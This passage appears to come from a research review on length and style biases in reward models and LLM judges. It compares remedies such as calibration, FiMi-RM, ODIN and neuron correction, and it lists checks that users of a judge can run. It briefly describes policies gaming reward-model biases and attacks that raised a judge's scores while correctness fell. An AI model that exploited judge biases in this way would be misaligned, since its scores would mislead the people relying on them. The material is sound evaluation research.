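Testing more features also produces more false alarms. If testers check ten independent features at the 5 percent level, they have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one change where none exists. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather flag a harmless remedy than miss a substitution, but a developer choosing between remedies would want to repeat the test before rejecting one.

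### How published remedies measure up

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works, and none reported enough to establish a clean success. Five showed a fall in quality in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own retest. Twelve others reported better policies but gave too little information about untargeted features, and the remaining 13 did not isolate the effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence. The standard for a clean success is demanding, and a remedy that was not shown to meet it may still have worked.

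Several training-time remedies from 2026 look promising on the measures they report. One adds altered comparisons to the reward model's training data. It raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 19 to 37 percent and shortened answers. Another, FiMi-RM, fits a curve to the relation between length and reward and trains the reward model to stop following it. Win rates rose and answers became shorter in all seven settings tested. A third, CROME, had a win rate of 59.9 percent, compared with 52.4 percent for the unrepaired reward model, but in best-of-N tests it refused harmless requests slightly more often. None of these results came with a margin of error.

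ODIN learns separate scores for length and quality, then discards the length score. In the original tests, it produced better policies at the same answer length. When another team rebuilt it, however, the resulting policy won 28 percent of comparisons with a policy trained without ODIN and lost 31 percent. The teams used different data and comparison methods, so the conflicting results do not show that ODIN is useless.

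Lamparth and colleagues retested two remedies for length bias by having five reward models choose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. One remedy, post-hoc calibration, estimates the typical reward at each length from a large set of answers and subtracts it. Across all AlpacaEval answers together, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The overall correlation reflects differences between prompts as well as between answers, since some prompts need longer answers than others. A correction fitted to all the answers together can therefore be wrong for choosing between two answers to one prompt.

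The calibrated reward models selected slightly worse answers in two of the five cases, slightly better ones in two, and about equally good ones in the other. Every win rate was within 2 points of 50 percent. These differences are hard to interpret because AlpacaEval's length correction is imperfect. On mathematics questions, calibration lowered the AllenAI reward model's accuracy from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

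The second remedy was the activation repair by Fein and colleagues. It improved the win rate for four of the five reward models, by up to 4.4 points above an even split, but lowered it to 46.2 percent for the AllenAI model. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so an independent test would be useful. The retest did not measure other features, and it cannot show whether the failures were overcorrection or substitution.

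### Correcting a reward model at the time of use

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to correct several biases at once without retraining. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they looked for individual neurons in the reward model whose activity rose or fell with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type and word overlap with the prompt. When the model scores a new answer, the method replaces each of these neurons' activity with that neuron's median over the 500 examples. This is meant to estimate how the answers would score if they did not differ in these features.

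The method changed 1.7 percent of the neurons in GRM, a small reward model, and 0.085 percent of those in FsfairX. The table compares the method with a simple length penalty and with the post-hoc calibration that Lamparth and colleagues retested, using accuracy on RM-Bench. Style favours the better answer in that benchmark's Easy setting and the worse answer in its Hard setting.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
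|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM | Calibration | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM | Neurons | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | Calibration | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Neurons | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Shinoda and colleagues stress that their neuron correction avoids the losses in the Easy setting that the other corrections cause, but this is mostly because it changes so little. A reward model unaffected by style would score about the same in both settings. The neuron correction barely narrows the gap between them for GRM and slightly widens it for FsfairX. Calibration closes the gap for GRM but reverses the bias of FsfairX. The plain length penalty has the highest overall accuracy for FsfairX and ties with calibration for GRM.

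When Shinoda and colleagues used the corrected reward models to label data for DPO, the share of pairs in which the longer answer won fell from 54.9 to 51.7 percent with GRM. With FsfairX it barely changed, from 63.2 to 63.4 percent. They attribute the difference to having edited fewer neurons in FsfairX.

They then trained Llama and Gemma models on these labels. The neuron correction raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 0.4 to 4.4 points across the four combinations of reward model and policy, but the length penalty raised it more in every case. On the ordinary win rate, which does not correct for length, the neuron correction raised the score in three of the four cases, while the length penalty lowered it in all four. Which remedy looks better therefore depends on whether the measure rewards length. Both measures rely on a GPT-4 judge, and Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge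 that such judges may share the biases under study.

With GRM, the length penalty may have replaced one bias with another. Gemma's answers became shorter than before DPO, but the average number of exclamation marks rose to 0.66 per answer, compared with 0.50 after training with the uncorrected reward model. With FsfairX the average stayed at 0.24, and the paper gives no margin of error, so the rise may be chance. The neuron correction did not have this side effect, and it raised truthfulness scores by at most one point in three of the four combinations. Shinoda and colleagues did not measure confidence or sycophancy, so an increase in either could have gone unnoticed.

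Neither they nor Lamparth and colleagues had anyone rewrite texts to beat a repaired reward model. Training a policy against the repaired model is a fairly close substitute, because training also favours whatever still raises the score. If a length penalty makes a policy more confident, a writer scored with the same penalty might also gain by sounding more confident. Standard style control did not reduce the lead of the restyled answers that Yang, Hooi and colleagues tested.

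### What users of a judge can check

Journals and employers that rely on an LLM judge usually can't retrain it, but they can test it on their own material. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes guidance from Google that starts with scoring the same text repeatedly. Large swings in the scores suggest that the grading instructions are too vague. The spread of these scores also provides the baseline for every other check. If scores for an unchanged text have a standard deviation of half a point, scoring each of two versions eight times can reliably reveal only a difference of about half a point or more.

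Paired rewrites show whether style affects the verdicts on a particular task. Results from other tasks may not carry over, because the same judge can favour markdown on one subject and not on another, as Soumik found. Fifty pairs, each shown in both orders, need only 100 verdicts, but any split between about 36 and 64 percent is then compatible with no preference. Detecting a modest bias takes a few hundred pairs. Someone must also check that each rewrite has kept the content, which takes more effort than collecting the verdicts. The test finds only the biases that the user thought to look for.

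According to Lagonsin, Google also recommends running at least two different models and comparing their scores. This helps most against quirks that only one judge has, and less against preferences that many models share, such as the one for model-written CV summaries. Yang, Sha and colleagues revised papers to raise one reviewer model's rating. Averaging that rating with another model's would have reduced the gain only from 1.42 points to 1.15, at twice the price. A large disagreement between judges may be more useful as a reason for a person to look at the text.

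Correctness needs its own check. Google suggests giving each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, to a separate judge, so that good formatting does not improve the score for accuracy. Style can affect ratings of substance, since reworded abstracts raised reviewer models' ratings for soundness more than their ratings for presentation. But those reviewers rated everything in one review, so the experiment doesn't show that separate judges would have prevented this. Where answers can be checked, an answer key or a working program is safer than a judge's score. In the attack by Alazraki and colleagues, the judge's scores rose while the share of correct final answers fell slightly. This kind of check takes little effort to run once somebody has built it, but it can't assess the originality of a paper or the promise of an applicant.

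Users can also compare the judge with human experts, provided they correct for agreement by chance. If the experts find 90 percent of answers acceptable, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with them 90 percent of the time but catches no errors. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that makes this correction, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which here gives (0.9 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 0. Experts' time is expensive, and their agreement with the judge does not prove that it is fair, since they may share its biases.

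Human review is most useful where a small change in score could change the decision. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, most irrelevant cues reversed uncertain verdicts far more often than confident ones. Sending the uncertain verdicts to a person would therefore catch many of the reversals with much less work than reviewing everything. It would miss a text whose score restyling had raised well above the threshold, so reviewers should also see a random sample of the confident verdicts. They should not see the judge's score first, and they need enough time to read for content. Length may sway even experts, as it seems to have swayed the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*.
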